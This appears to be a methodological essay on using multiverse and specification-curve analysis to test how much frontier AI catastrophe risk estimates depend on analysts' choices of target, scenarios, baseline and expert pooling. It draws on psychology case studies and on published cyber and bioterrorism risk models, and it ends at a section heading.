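# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of frontier AI risk estimates

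## Multiverse analysis and the parts of an AI risk estimate

Multiverse analysis measures how much a result depends on decisions that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The analyst lists those decisions and the acceptable options for each, repeats the calculation under every combination of options, and publishes all the results. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method in the 2010s for experiments and surveys. Analysts could also apply it to estimates of the risk that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, will cause a catastrophe.

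Suppose a developer announces that its new model adds $1 billion a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks on power grids. To get that figure, an analyst had to decide which attacks to count, what the world would look like without the model, how to split an attack into steps and whose judgement to trust. Each of these decisions is a *choice point*, where the analyst must pick one of several options. Picking one option at every choice point gives a *specification*, and each specification yields one estimate. The *multiverse* is the set of all specifications that the analyst judges defensible, together with their estimates.

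It would hardly matter which result the developer published if all the results lay within a factor of two of each other. But if the highest were 1,000 times the lowest, a developer with a risk limit to meet (a stated maximum for the probability or expected harm of a catastrophe) would have much more freedom to choose one that met it.

### How undisclosed choices steer a result

The worry comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, ran a real experiment in support of something impossible. They had students listen either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to "Kalimba", an instrumental piece that comes with Windows 7, and then asked for their birth dates. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger. The difference was statistically significant, with p = 0.040. (The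 p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the song has no effect, and researchers usually accept anything below 0.05.)

That account is true, but it leaves out several facts. The study had 34 participants, not just the 20 in the write-up. A third group heard a children's song, and the students answered about ten other questions. The researchers looked at the results after roughly every ten participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, p rises to 0.33.

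Simmons and colleagues then used simulated data with no real effect to measure how much such freedom raises the false-positive rate. The rate is 5% for an analyst who fixes one test in advance and 9.5% for one who may choose between two outcome measures or average them. It is 7.7% when the analyst may add ten observations per group if the first test is not significant, 11.7% with the option of controlling for gender, and 12.6% with the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions. With all four freedoms together, the rate is 60.7%.

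All of this can happen in good faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the right choice combined with a wish for a particular answer, which leads people to sincerely believe the option that suits them is correct. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem can arise even when the researcher runs only one analysis. In their invented example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better than Republicans on a maths problem about health care and worse on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can theorise that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher runs only the test that the data suggested, and can honestly deny having fished for a result.

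The same thing can happen to a risk analyst who has no dataset. She calculates a total, finds it surprisingly high, rechecks the steps and replaces an assumption that looks weak on a second reading. She would have kept that assumption if the total had been low, so the final figure is biased in one direction even though each revision is sensible.

### Publishing all the results instead of one

One remedy is for researchers to commit to their choices before they see the data. This prevents the data from influencing the choices, but readers still see only one result and can't tell how other reasonable choices would have changed it. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed running all the reasonable versions of an analysis and named the method "multiverse analysis".

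Steegen et al. demonstrated multiverse analysis on two published studies which had found that women's religiosity and politics vary with the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Processing the data required five choices, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single. Steegen et al. took alternatives from earlier papers by the same research team where they could. For the first study, the options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 are internally inconsistent, leaving 120. The published result on religiosity had p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a significant result.

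*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a parallel proposal from the researchers who ran the Beatles experiment. The analyst identifies the justified and non-redundant specifications, plots their results, and tests the whole set jointly. The plot, called the *specification curve*, shows all the estimates in order of size, with a panel below that marks which options produced each one.

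Their best-known reanalysis concerns a 2014 paper by Kiju Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Critics replied in four published letters. Two objected that the analysis included outliers, storms with more than 100 deaths. Another wanted the regression to include an interaction between a storm's intensity and the dollar damage it did, and the fourth wanted dollar damage left out altogether. In the working-paper version, *Specification Curve* (2015), the reanalysis has five choice points:

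- which storms to leave out as outliers (Jung and colleagues dropped the two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey, while the alternatives run from dropping none to dropping five)
- how to measure the femininity of a name, on a scale from 1 to 11 or simply as male or female
- which other variables to control for
- which type of regression to run
- whether to test the effect of the name by itself, or an effect that grows with the severity of the storm

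The combinations come to 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranges from one death fewer to twelve deaths more, with a median of 1.63 more. Nearly all the estimates (1,704) have the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 are statistically significant. The lower panel shows that a negative estimate requires a fairly odd combination of choices, including no control for the year and a logarithmic measure of damage.

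Jung and colleagues and their critics disagreed about which analyses were valid, and that sort of dispute can go on forever. Unlike the four letters, the exercise by Simonsohn and colleagues let readers assess the effect without settling the dispute. Even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary decision makes the effect nonsignificant.

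For the joint test, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, so that any link between name and deaths could only be due to chance, and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the 37 found in the original data are about as many as chance alone would produce, or somewhat fewer.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists eight closely related methods and calls the whole family "multiverse analysis". One of the eight, vibration analysis, reports the ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest, which shows how many orders of magnitude the results span. Another, extreme bounds analysis, dates from 1983 and looks for the smallest and largest estimates with little regard for how they arose. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to draw multiverse results, describes an ongoing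 disagreement between analysts who treat the estimates as meaningful on their own and others, apparently the majority, who hold that an estimate means nothing apart from the specification behind it. The majority view looks right for AI risk, because a spread of three orders of magnitude is alarming if it comes from a real dispute about attackers but trivial if it comes from one option that nobody would defend on a second look.

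### How a quantitative AI risk estimate is built

The most explicit recipe so far comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as harm that arises from a sequence of events, and calculate it as a product:

**expected harm per year = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

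For deliberate misuse, the frequency is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes per year. If an attack requires k steps in sequence, its probability of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where pᵢ is the probability of completing step i given success in all earlier steps.

The power-grid figure above could come from invented numbers like these. With the new model available, attackers make 20 attempts a year, 3 in 1,000 succeed, and each success causes $20 billion in damage, so the expected harm is 20 × 0.003 × $20 billion = $1.2 billion a year. This is the *absolute risk*, the total risk with the AI system present. In the *baseline*, the situation without any AI, attackers make 10 attempts a year and 1 in 1,000 succeeds, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. The difference, $1 billion a year, is the *marginal risk*, the part that the AI adds.

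Murray and colleagues produce their estimates in six steps, which they developed mainly on cyberattacks. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the steps in full.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The analysts cross types of attacker, target and method of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they prune the list by historical record, by plausibility, and by the ways in which AI is likely to help. The companion paper ends up with nine scenarios.
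2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the steps of the attack with their probabilities, and the damage. This breakdown is the *decomposition*. The analysts keep splitting a step until they think an expert could put a number on it.
3. **Set the baseline.** They estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from incident reports, past cases and other statistics, and have a specialist review the result. As a check on the reviewing, they once sent a specialist twelve probabilities of which they had falsified three, with matching rationales. He objected to all three.
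4. **Choose capability indicators.** Nobody can observe directly how much a new model helps an attacker, so the analysts look for measurable stand-ins. At present these are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, whose tasks the analysts rank by difficulty.
5. **Estimate the AI's effect.** Experts answer questions of the form: if this is the hardest task that a model can do, how likely is an attacker with that model to get through this step? They do so for about five tasks of rising difficulty, and give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the companion study. Because experts are scarce, the analysts also have a language model play five experts with different backgrounds.
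6. **Combine.** A simulation turns the separate estimates into a distribution for the total, which supports statements such as "a probability of X% that damage exceeds $Y in a year".

The reviewer caught the three false figures, which is reassuring about step 3, but he was one person looking at one scenario. Planting false figures tests only whether an expert will notice a bad number. It cannot show whether another competent team would have chosen the same scenarios or divided the attack into the same steps, and a multiverse analysis would vary those decisions.

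### What a Monte Carlo simulation leaves fixed

Step 6 uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each factor from the range the experts gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of totals, which is easily mistaken for the result of a multiverse analysis.

The Monte Carlo simulation draws from the experts' ranges, which express doubt about a number but take the model as given. The list of scenarios, the order of the steps and the meaning of "baseline" stay the same in every draw. Murray and colleagues are open about several such decisions. For example, they set the "leak" term to zero for simplicity. Fault-tree models of this kind normally include this term to allow for routes to harm that the model omits. Because the term is zero in every draw, more draws would not show how much that decision matters. That would require running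 the whole simulation again with a leak term above zero. A multiverse of AI risk estimates would consist of many such runs, each with its own Monte Carlo spread.

The boundary is slightly blurred. In each draw, Murray and colleagues take all the values from one randomly chosen expert, so disagreement between experts enters the spread. An analyst could treat other choice points the same way, by weighting the options and sampling from them. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of recent work that some statisticians do weight and average the specifications of a multiverse. But choosing the weights adds another choice point, and the separate answers are hard to recover from the single blended distribution that results.

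The other familiar check is a one-at-a-time sensitivity test, in which the analyst changes one choice in the preferred specification, notes the effect, and restores the original choice before changing the next. This test misses interactions between choices. The menstrual-cycle data of Steegen et al. provide an example. In the second study, the published result on social political attitudes had p = 0.001. Excluding the women who were unsure of their dates raises p to 0.01, and so does excluding only the women whose relationship status was ambiguous. A one-at-a-time test would therefore count the finding as robust to each exclusion, but making both together raises p to 0.24.

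This would not be a problem for a risk estimate that is purely a product. Doubling one factor doubles the total whatever the other factors are, so the effects of single changes can be multiplied together. But real estimates also add up scenarios and subtract baselines, which can make the effect of one choice depend on the others. In the invented power-grid example, suppose the analyst can report either absolute or marginal risk. She can also choose as her baseline either a world without AI or one in which attackers already have last year's models. In the second world, attackers make the same 20 attempts and succeed 2.8 times in 1,000, for an expected harm of $1.12 billion.

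| Reported quantity | Baseline: no AI | Baseline: last year's models |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Marginal risk | $1 billion | $80 million |

Starting from the top left, changing only the baseline leaves the figure unchanged, and switching only to marginal risk lowers it by a sixth. Making both changes lowers it by a factor of 15. An analyst who tested one choice at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

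### Judgements in place of data

Most published multiverses reanalyse a dataset. All three case studies in Linde and colleagues do, and so does *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which draws specification curves for published empirical papers and plots each estimate as a ratio to the published estimate. Simonsohn and colleagues also needed a dataset for their joint test on the hurricanes, because the test involved shuffling a column of names.

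An AI risk estimate has no such column. When an expert puts the chance of getting through a step at 3 in 1,000, there are no observations behind the figure to shuffle, and Murray and colleagues say that data on harm directly linked to AI are scarce. There is also no useful null hypothesis, since hardly anybody wants to know whether the risk is exactly zero. The significance test on the curve therefore does not apply. The share of specifications under some limit is also not the probability that the risk is under it, because an analyst who thinks of four more generous baselines changes that share without learning anything about attackers.

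The descriptive half of the method still applies, because the analyst can list the choice points, run the combinations, order the results and mark which options produced them without a p-value. Steegen et al. say explicitly that their method works with other measures of uncertainty and sets no threshold for calling a result robust. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* mentions a similar case, a multiverse of excess mortality (deaths above the number that would otherwise have occurred) under alternative baseline periods. Like the added risk from an AI model, excess mortality is a marginal quantity with a disputed counterfactual. In a mortality study, however, somebody has counted the actual deaths, so only the counterfactual is open to argument. For AI catastrophes, the risk with the model and the risk without it are both open to argument.

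As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a catastrophe estimate for frontier AI. This is not very surprising, because there has been little to reanalyse. Murray and colleagues call quantitative risk modelling for AI "still in its infancy", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of established risk methods on frontier AI remains "comparatively limited". The effort involved must also play a part. One SaferAI risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of skills, so asking them to repeat it for a hundred specifications is impractical. But many choices can be varied without new expert judgements. Anyone who has the experts' original answers can recompute the total with a different rule for *pooling* them (combining several experts' estimates into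 one), or with a different baseline if the experts supplied numbers for it.

The nearest published work on frontier AI addresses a related problem, catastrophes that no analyst has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a second, independent group estimate their likelihood and damage, much as an insurance underwriter would. A multiverse analysis cannot help with unimagined catastrophes because it only combines options that somebody has already written down.

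## Deciding what is being estimated and which alternatives are defensible

Two analysts can agree on every fact about an attack and still publish estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. Suppose both accept the power-grid figures of 20 attempts a year and 3 successes per 1,000 attempts, and agree that 1 in 50 successful attacks would cause more than $100 billion in damage.

Suppose two analysts agree that attackers make 20 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, and that one in 50 successful attacks causes more than $100 billion in damage. One analyst reports the probability of at least one successful attack in the next ten years, which is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%. The other reports the probability of an attack that causes more than $100 billion in damage in the next year, which is 20 × 0.003 × 1/50, or about 0.12%. The first estimate is almost 400 times the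 second only because the analysts answered different questions. If both numbers went into one multiverse, the gap would look like enormous uncertainty about attackers.

So before listing any alternatives, the analyst has to write down the *target quantity*, meaning exactly what she is estimating. For a catastrophe estimate that takes four entries:

- the harm and its size ("more than $100 billion in damage from attacks on power grids", not "serious cyber harm")
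- the period, such as one calendar year or the whole time the model is on sale
- the system or systems covered, which could be one model, everything the developer sells, or every model of similar ability, with or without stolen copies
- the comparison, meaning either absolute risk or marginal risk over a stated baseline

If the estimate will be compared with a risk limit, the wording of the limit should settle all four, because a ten-year probability, for example, isn't comparable with a one-year limit.

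*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* requires all specifications to refer to the same quantity, or at least to comparable quantities on one scale, because otherwise the distance between two results may only reflect a change of question. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a published example of this problem. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran a set of multiverse analyses in political science and concluded that results vary a great deal with the choice of model. When Auspurg (2025) reanalysed the work with one clearly stated target, many of the models no longer had a justification, and those models had produced much of the variation.

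Rohrer and colleagues allow one exception, which is that someone criticising a line of research may reasonably mix targets if researchers might plausibly have tried them all. A developer that picks its target after seeing the numbers is using the same freedom, and a critic could fairly compare those targets to show how much freedom there was. But the resulting spread measures that freedom, not the uncertainty about any one risk.

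### Why mixing unequal alternatives misleads

A shared target isn't enough, because some ways of estimating it are simply worse than others. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, complain that analysts fill their multiverses with options they call arbitrary and rarely explain why. They sort the decisions into three types:

- **Equivalent (Type E).** There is good reason to expect the options to give practically the same answer, so they belong in one multiverse.
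- **Not equivalent (Type N).** One option is better justified than another. It may measure the thing more accurately, estimate it more precisely, or be the only one that addresses the intended effect. The worse option should stay out, or go into a separate analysis.
- **Uncertain (Type U).** The options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. The analyst should examine them separately and treat the exercise as exploratory.

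Del Giudice and Gangestad distinguish uncertain choices from equivalent ones. The two are easy to confuse because the analyst has no favourite in either case, but her pick may matter a lot when she is uncertain, whereas it doesn't matter when the options are equivalent.

Simulated data on 300 people show how analytic choices can distort an estimate. The true direct effect is that a rise of one standard deviation in inflammation raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. Four biological markers measure inflammation, one of them badly. Inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so adjusting for fatigue distorts the estimate.

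The first analysis mechanically combined 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, giving 1,216 specifications. The estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01. Anyone who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

Then they went through the choices one at a time and threw out about 99% of the specifications. They kept two composite measures of inflammation and three outlier rules, which they judged equivalent. They treated the role of fatigue as uncertain because the data could not show whether it was a consequence of depression or a cause. That gave two multiverses of six specifications each. The estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.16 without the adjustment for fatigue and from −0.04 to 0.01 with it.

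Mixing had therefore inflated the spread among answers that should have agreed and hidden the one disagreement that mattered. This is easy to do by accident. With five choice points and two options at each, one of them clearly better, only 1/32 of the specifications (about 3%) use the better option every time. With three options at each, the share is 0.4%.

The test conditions were favourable, because Del Giudice and Gangestad constructed the data and knew the right answer. They also concede that the specification curve for all 1,216 results showed fairly plainly that the sign of the effect depended on fatigue. The misleading part was the median, so there is good reason to keep the lower panel of the curve and to distrust any single number that summarises a multiverse.

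### Sorting the choices in an AI risk estimate

Del Giudice and Gangestad wrote for psychologists, but their way of sorting alternatives applies fairly easily to the power-grid example. Suppose the target is the marginal risk over last year's models.

| Choice point | Equivalent | Not equivalent | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Sorting the same attackers into three groups or five | Leaving out a type of attack that the target includes | Whether to model a method of attack that has never yet worked |
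| Baseline | Two incident databases with similar coverage | Comparing with a world without AI | How quickly attackers would have improved anyway |
| Decomposition | Splitting "gain access" into two steps or three, if experts answer consistently | Allowing nothing for unlisted routes to harm, when the analysts believe that some exist | How large that allowance should be |
| Pooling | Two expert panels recruited in the same way | Counting an answer from an expert who misread the question | Which kind of average to use, or whether a language model can stand in for the experts |

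If the analyst can predict which alternative will give the higher estimate before calculating anything, the choice between them isn't arbitrary. For example, leaving out a scenario can only lower the absolute risk, and so can setting the "leak" term to zero, as Murray and colleagues do.

Equivalent options give nearly the same answer almost by definition, so a multiverse made only of those would always make an AI risk estimate look robust. Any spread of several orders of magnitude has to come mostly from uncertain choices, which Del Giudice and Gangestad want put in separate multiverses. Four uncertain choices with two options each would mean 16 multiverses. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common, and note that splitting them up makes more work for both author and reader.

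*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method for several disciplines, defines an analysis as *defensible* if it could survive peer review as the only analysis in a paper. Equivalence is an optional further test that compares defensible analyses with one another. Someone who wants the best estimate of the risk needs to apply both tests. But someone who asks how easily a developer could pick a convenient number should include every defensible option, equivalent or not, because the developer could have published any of them. The analyst can still mark the uncertain choices on the curve and decline to average across them.

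### Leaving combinations out

Options that are good individually can still form bad combinations. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* lets the analyst drop any combination that is invalid, unjustified, redundant or irrelevant to the target. The power-grid example includes a redundant combination, because absolute risk doesn't depend on the baseline and is therefore the same under both baselines. Short and colleagues add that the analyst should publish the dropped combinations, with reasons, so that readers can look for bias.

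The "geometric" part concerns what the analyst does with the specifications that remain. Each one contributes a whole probability distribution, such as the Monte Carlo spread of an AI risk estimate, instead of a single number. The analyst then measures how far apart the distributions lie. For two bell-shaped distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the default measure (the Wasserstein distance) is

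**distance = √[(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²]**

Two specifications with the same mean but different spreads count as different, although a curve of the means alone would show them as identical. The largest distance between any two specifications is the *diameter* of the multiverse. Damage estimates that span several orders of magnitude aren't bell-shaped in dollars, so an AI risk analyst would probably want to use their logarithms.

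All of these measures depend on which specifications the analyst admits. The paper shows how much by returning to the hurricane names with a new list. Four control variables appear in every model, and the specifications differ only in how each one enters the regression: unchanged, as a logarithm, as a square root or with a squared term. That makes 4⁴ = 256 specifications. Every estimate is positive, and a joint test gives p = 0.047, whereas the joint test by Simonsohn and colleagues had found nothing beyond chance. The two tests work differently, so the lists may not explain the whole contrast. But both lists look reasonable, and a reader who saw only one would misjudge how settled the matter is.

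### Who draws up the list

Two groups of academics with no stake in hurricanes got very different results from the same data, and a company with a product waiting for release could skew its analysis deliberately. It could leave out the options that give high risk estimates, or add near-duplicates of the options that give low ones, which raises the share of results under the limit. It could also add implausible options that give very high estimates, so that the analysis looks too uncertain to act on.

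In a University of Washington dissertation on how researchers make analytic decisions, Liu confirms that they may try different choices in search of desirable results, but also finds other reasons they explore alternatives and then don't report them.

The easiest remedy is to make the analyst write a reason beside each option. Del Giudice and Gangestad rely on this when they answer the charge that their sorting invites cherry-picking, since researchers must argue from evidence or theory that two options are equivalent. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, grade such reasons on five levels. At the lowest, the choice is implicit, perhaps a software default that nobody noticed. Above that come convention, general rules of thumb, properties of the data at hand and, at the top, a causal theory of the subject.

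Cassee and Feldt looked at 14 studies of how some event, such as the adoption of a new tool, changed the work of software projects. Each study grouped activity into data points covering a set number of days. Most used 30 days, and none of the 14 gave a reason for its choice. Cassee and Feldt then reran one of these studies, an earlier paper by Cassee, under 3,072 specifications. Only six reproduced all its findings, although in about a third of the others this was because at least one statistical model failed to fit. Changing only the number of days per data point, the choice that mattered most, altered the overall outcome in 86% of cases.

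They also found that one team left out the month around the event because it had informally noticed some disruption in a few projects, and that three later papers copied the rule. AI risk modelling is young enough that its early shortcuts, such as setting the leak term to zero, could also be copied into later work.

This is decent evidence that reasons are missing where readers need them, but it doesn't show that requiring them would change anyone's choices. A developer's staff can surely write a plausible justification for an option they chose because of the result it gave.

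Registration goes further by having the analyst deposit the list with a third party before anyone knows the results, so the analyst can't quietly drop options that turn out badly. Short and colleagues recommend it, citing a study of 15,992 test statistics by Brodeur and colleagues (2024) as evidence that registering a detailed analysis plan can reduce selective reporting. This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, though it comes from ordinary analysis plans, not multiverses.

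Preregistering the list of alternatives may not transfer well to AI risk. A risk analyst can often guess her results in advance because so much of the calculation is arithmetic, whereas a psychologist has to collect data first. For example, a baseline that already contains strong models will predictably shrink the marginal risk. Short and colleagues warn about analysts who favour the options they expect to give the desired result. Registering the list before the experts supply their numbers would help with pooling rules, where the direction of the effect is harder to guess, but would do much less for baselines.

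The record-keeping, at least, is not difficult. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (Raitses, 2026) describes a write-once log that gives each declared option and each result an identifier calculated from its content, so any later edit would produce a different identifier. The paper demonstrates the log on only four runs of a route-finding problem. A log like this could prove that a developer had not altered its list since depositing it, but not that the developer hadn't tried other lists in private first.

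A list set by a regulator or an outside panel would make those private trials pointless. Short and colleagues describe comparable ways that scientists already compile lists, including literature reviews, expert panels, and projects in which many teams each submit the one analysis they prefer. All of these involve judgement. A literature review inherits the biases of what journals publish, and a panel can list only what its members know. Gaps in a panel's knowledge are likely to be a worse problem for frontier AI, since many of the people who know a model best work for the company that built it. The case for an outside list is that a panel that gains nothing from a low estimate has no motive to leave out analyses that produce high ones. That seems right, but the effect has not been measured.

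Letting critics add their own options has changed the conclusions in at least one well-known dispute. Orben and Przybylski (2019) used specification curve analysis and concluded that any link between digital technology and adolescent well-being is small. Del Giudice and Gangestad object to the more than 15,000 makeshift measures of well-being in that multiverse, many of them built from a handful of questionnaire items. About 80% of the variation in one full 25-item questionnaire is signal rather than noise, compared with about 14% for a single item. Twenge and colleagues (2022) ran a specification curve on the same data with different choices and, as Rohrer and colleagues recount, found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

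Part of that reversal comes from a change of target, from technology in general to social media and from adolescents to girls. The critics showed that the answer depends on a choice readers might have overlooked, which is not quite a refutation of the original. Twenge and colleagues could run their analysis only because they had the data. If a developer publishes its curve but not its experts' answers, outsiders can't calculate the result of an option they want to add. Critics can also pad the list of options, so they too should have to write down their reasons.

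### Disputing the list item by item

All of these remedies depend on a judgement about which alternatives are defensible. Rohrer and colleagues warn that every researcher may end up with a personal multiverse and, in the worst case, will call options equivalent when that supports the desired result. The number of analyses then makes the conclusion look rigorous. Criticising one analysis properly takes some effort, and criticising hundreds, each with its own flaws, may be impossible.

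The usual reply is that critics can dispute a published list of options item by item. This is easier than the number of specifications suggests, because five choice points with four options each produce 1,024 specifications from only 20 options. A critic who finds one option indefensible can remove it, along with a quarter of the specifications, and everyone can see how the range changes. With a single published estimate, the critic would first have to discover that a choice had been made.

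The reply is weaker against omissions, because a critic can't remove an option that was never listed. Correcting an omission takes someone who knows the subject well enough to think of the missing option and has access to the inputs needed to run it. When the developer draws up the list, the right to add options therefore matters more than the right to remove them.

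## Choices of scenarios and baseline

A scenario the analyst leaves out adds nothing to the total, and any risk she assigns to the baseline does not count toward the marginal figure. She makes both choices before anyone estimates a probability, and together they can change a catastrophe estimate by more than an order of magnitude.

### How 560 cyberattack scenarios became nine

SaferAI began its cyber work with three existing lists. RAND, an American research organisation, grades cyber operations on five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The US government names 16 critical sectors, such as energy and health care. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) distinguish seven types of attack, including phishing. Together, these give 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.

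The analysts cut these down with four rules, which appear in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*:

- Favour attacks that have been common in the past.
- Drop unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Keep only attacks in which AI should help noticeably, by making success likelier, attacks more frequent or better-defended targets reachable.
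- Drop near-duplicates.

They also merged the sectors into four groups, rewrote the types of attack (phishing, for instance, is only one step of an attack) and revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. The final nine scenarios are phishing by hobbyists, data theft with bought passwords, the trade in stolen logins, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by states. They included both sizes to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger victims.

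None of these rules is unreasonable, but they change the risk estimate. Preferring common attacks works much better for ordinary crime than for catastrophes, most of which have never happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that it may be acceptable over a 12-month horizon, because novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk. That is plausible for the damage in a typical year, but a rare attack could do more damage than all the typical ones combined. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

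The rule about AI's help has the opposite effect. It raises the average proportional increase by removing attacks that AI barely affects.

The choice of scenarios can change the conclusion. With the AI systems of late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The analysts attribute the two decreases to the language models that stood in for experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The decreases are therefore probably artefacts, at least in part. Still, anyone who published only the espionage scenario could have reported that AI reduced the risk. Leaving out either of the two scenarios with decreases would raise the total marginal risk but lower the absolute risk.

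### Why a partial list tends to give a lower bound

SaferAI's analysts don't give the change in total cyber risk, which someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know. They narrowed each scenario until experts could estimate it credibly, and each narrowing left more of the total uncovered. For example, "ransomware against small companies" became ransomware that enters through a flaw in a public-facing application and then both encrypts and steals the victim's data.

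*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. They conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of the ways harm could come about. A lower bound is useful for comparing two defences or finding the main route to harm, but much less useful for showing that a risk is under a limit, which takes an upper bound. They also note that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogues of attacks, and there are no past cases to start from for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

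A sum over some of the scenarios is a lower bound on what the analyst would have found with a complete list, but it can exceed the true risk. The sum can easily be too high if experts overestimate every step, and overlapping scenarios can also inflate it. One of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers criminals who steal logins and sell them, and much of the damage comes later, when buyers use the logins for ransomware. An analyst who added a separate scenario for those buyers would count the same damage twice.

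### A model of one scenario: lone-actor bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) analyses a single scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, not directed by any state or terrorist organisation, engineers a known virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. His evidence includes case studies, expert interviews and a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

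The model has six factors, some of which differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else:

| Factor | Baseline (biologists / graduates / others) | With the assumed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
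| Share who would get past practical obstacles and the police | Higher for biologists | Unchanged |
| Attempts per year per million people | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

The right-hand column assumes that a randomised trial finds AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months, and that AI raises such graduates' attack plans to a standard that a panel of security experts would call satisfactory. Righetti adds some indirect effects by judgement. For example, he doubles the biologists' success rate, and he doubles the graduates' attempt rate because he expects more people to try something they think will work. He assumes no new safeguards, because the purpose is to show what safeguards would be worth.

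Under these assumptions, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion.

With AI, the number of people able to make a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, since most of the newcomers belong to groups that rarely attempt an attack. Multiplying the central values shows that biologists account for roughly 70% of the baseline risk but only about 20% of the risk with AI, while the graduates' share rises to about 60%. An analyst who had modelled only the biologists, on the reasonable grounds that they are the realistic attackers today, would have found that AI only doubles the risk. Selecting scenarios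 by who is a plausible attacker today can therefore exclude the people for whom AI makes the most difference.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probabilities are 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI (range 0.1% to 3.3%). Their median for expected deaths with AI is 8,000 a year (range 550 to 250,000). This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be. They also reviewed a scenario he had already chosen.

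That scenario is a small part of biological risk. Righetti excludes larger groups, state programmes, anthrax and accidents, among others, and says his result might be better seen as a lower bound for the total. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. SaferAI's rule about AI's help has a similar effect. It would therefore be a mistake to scale up the marginal risk of such scenarios as if the omitted ones were similar. A state programme, for example, might well pose a larger absolute risk and gain less from AI.

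### One scenario, several, or several plus an allowance

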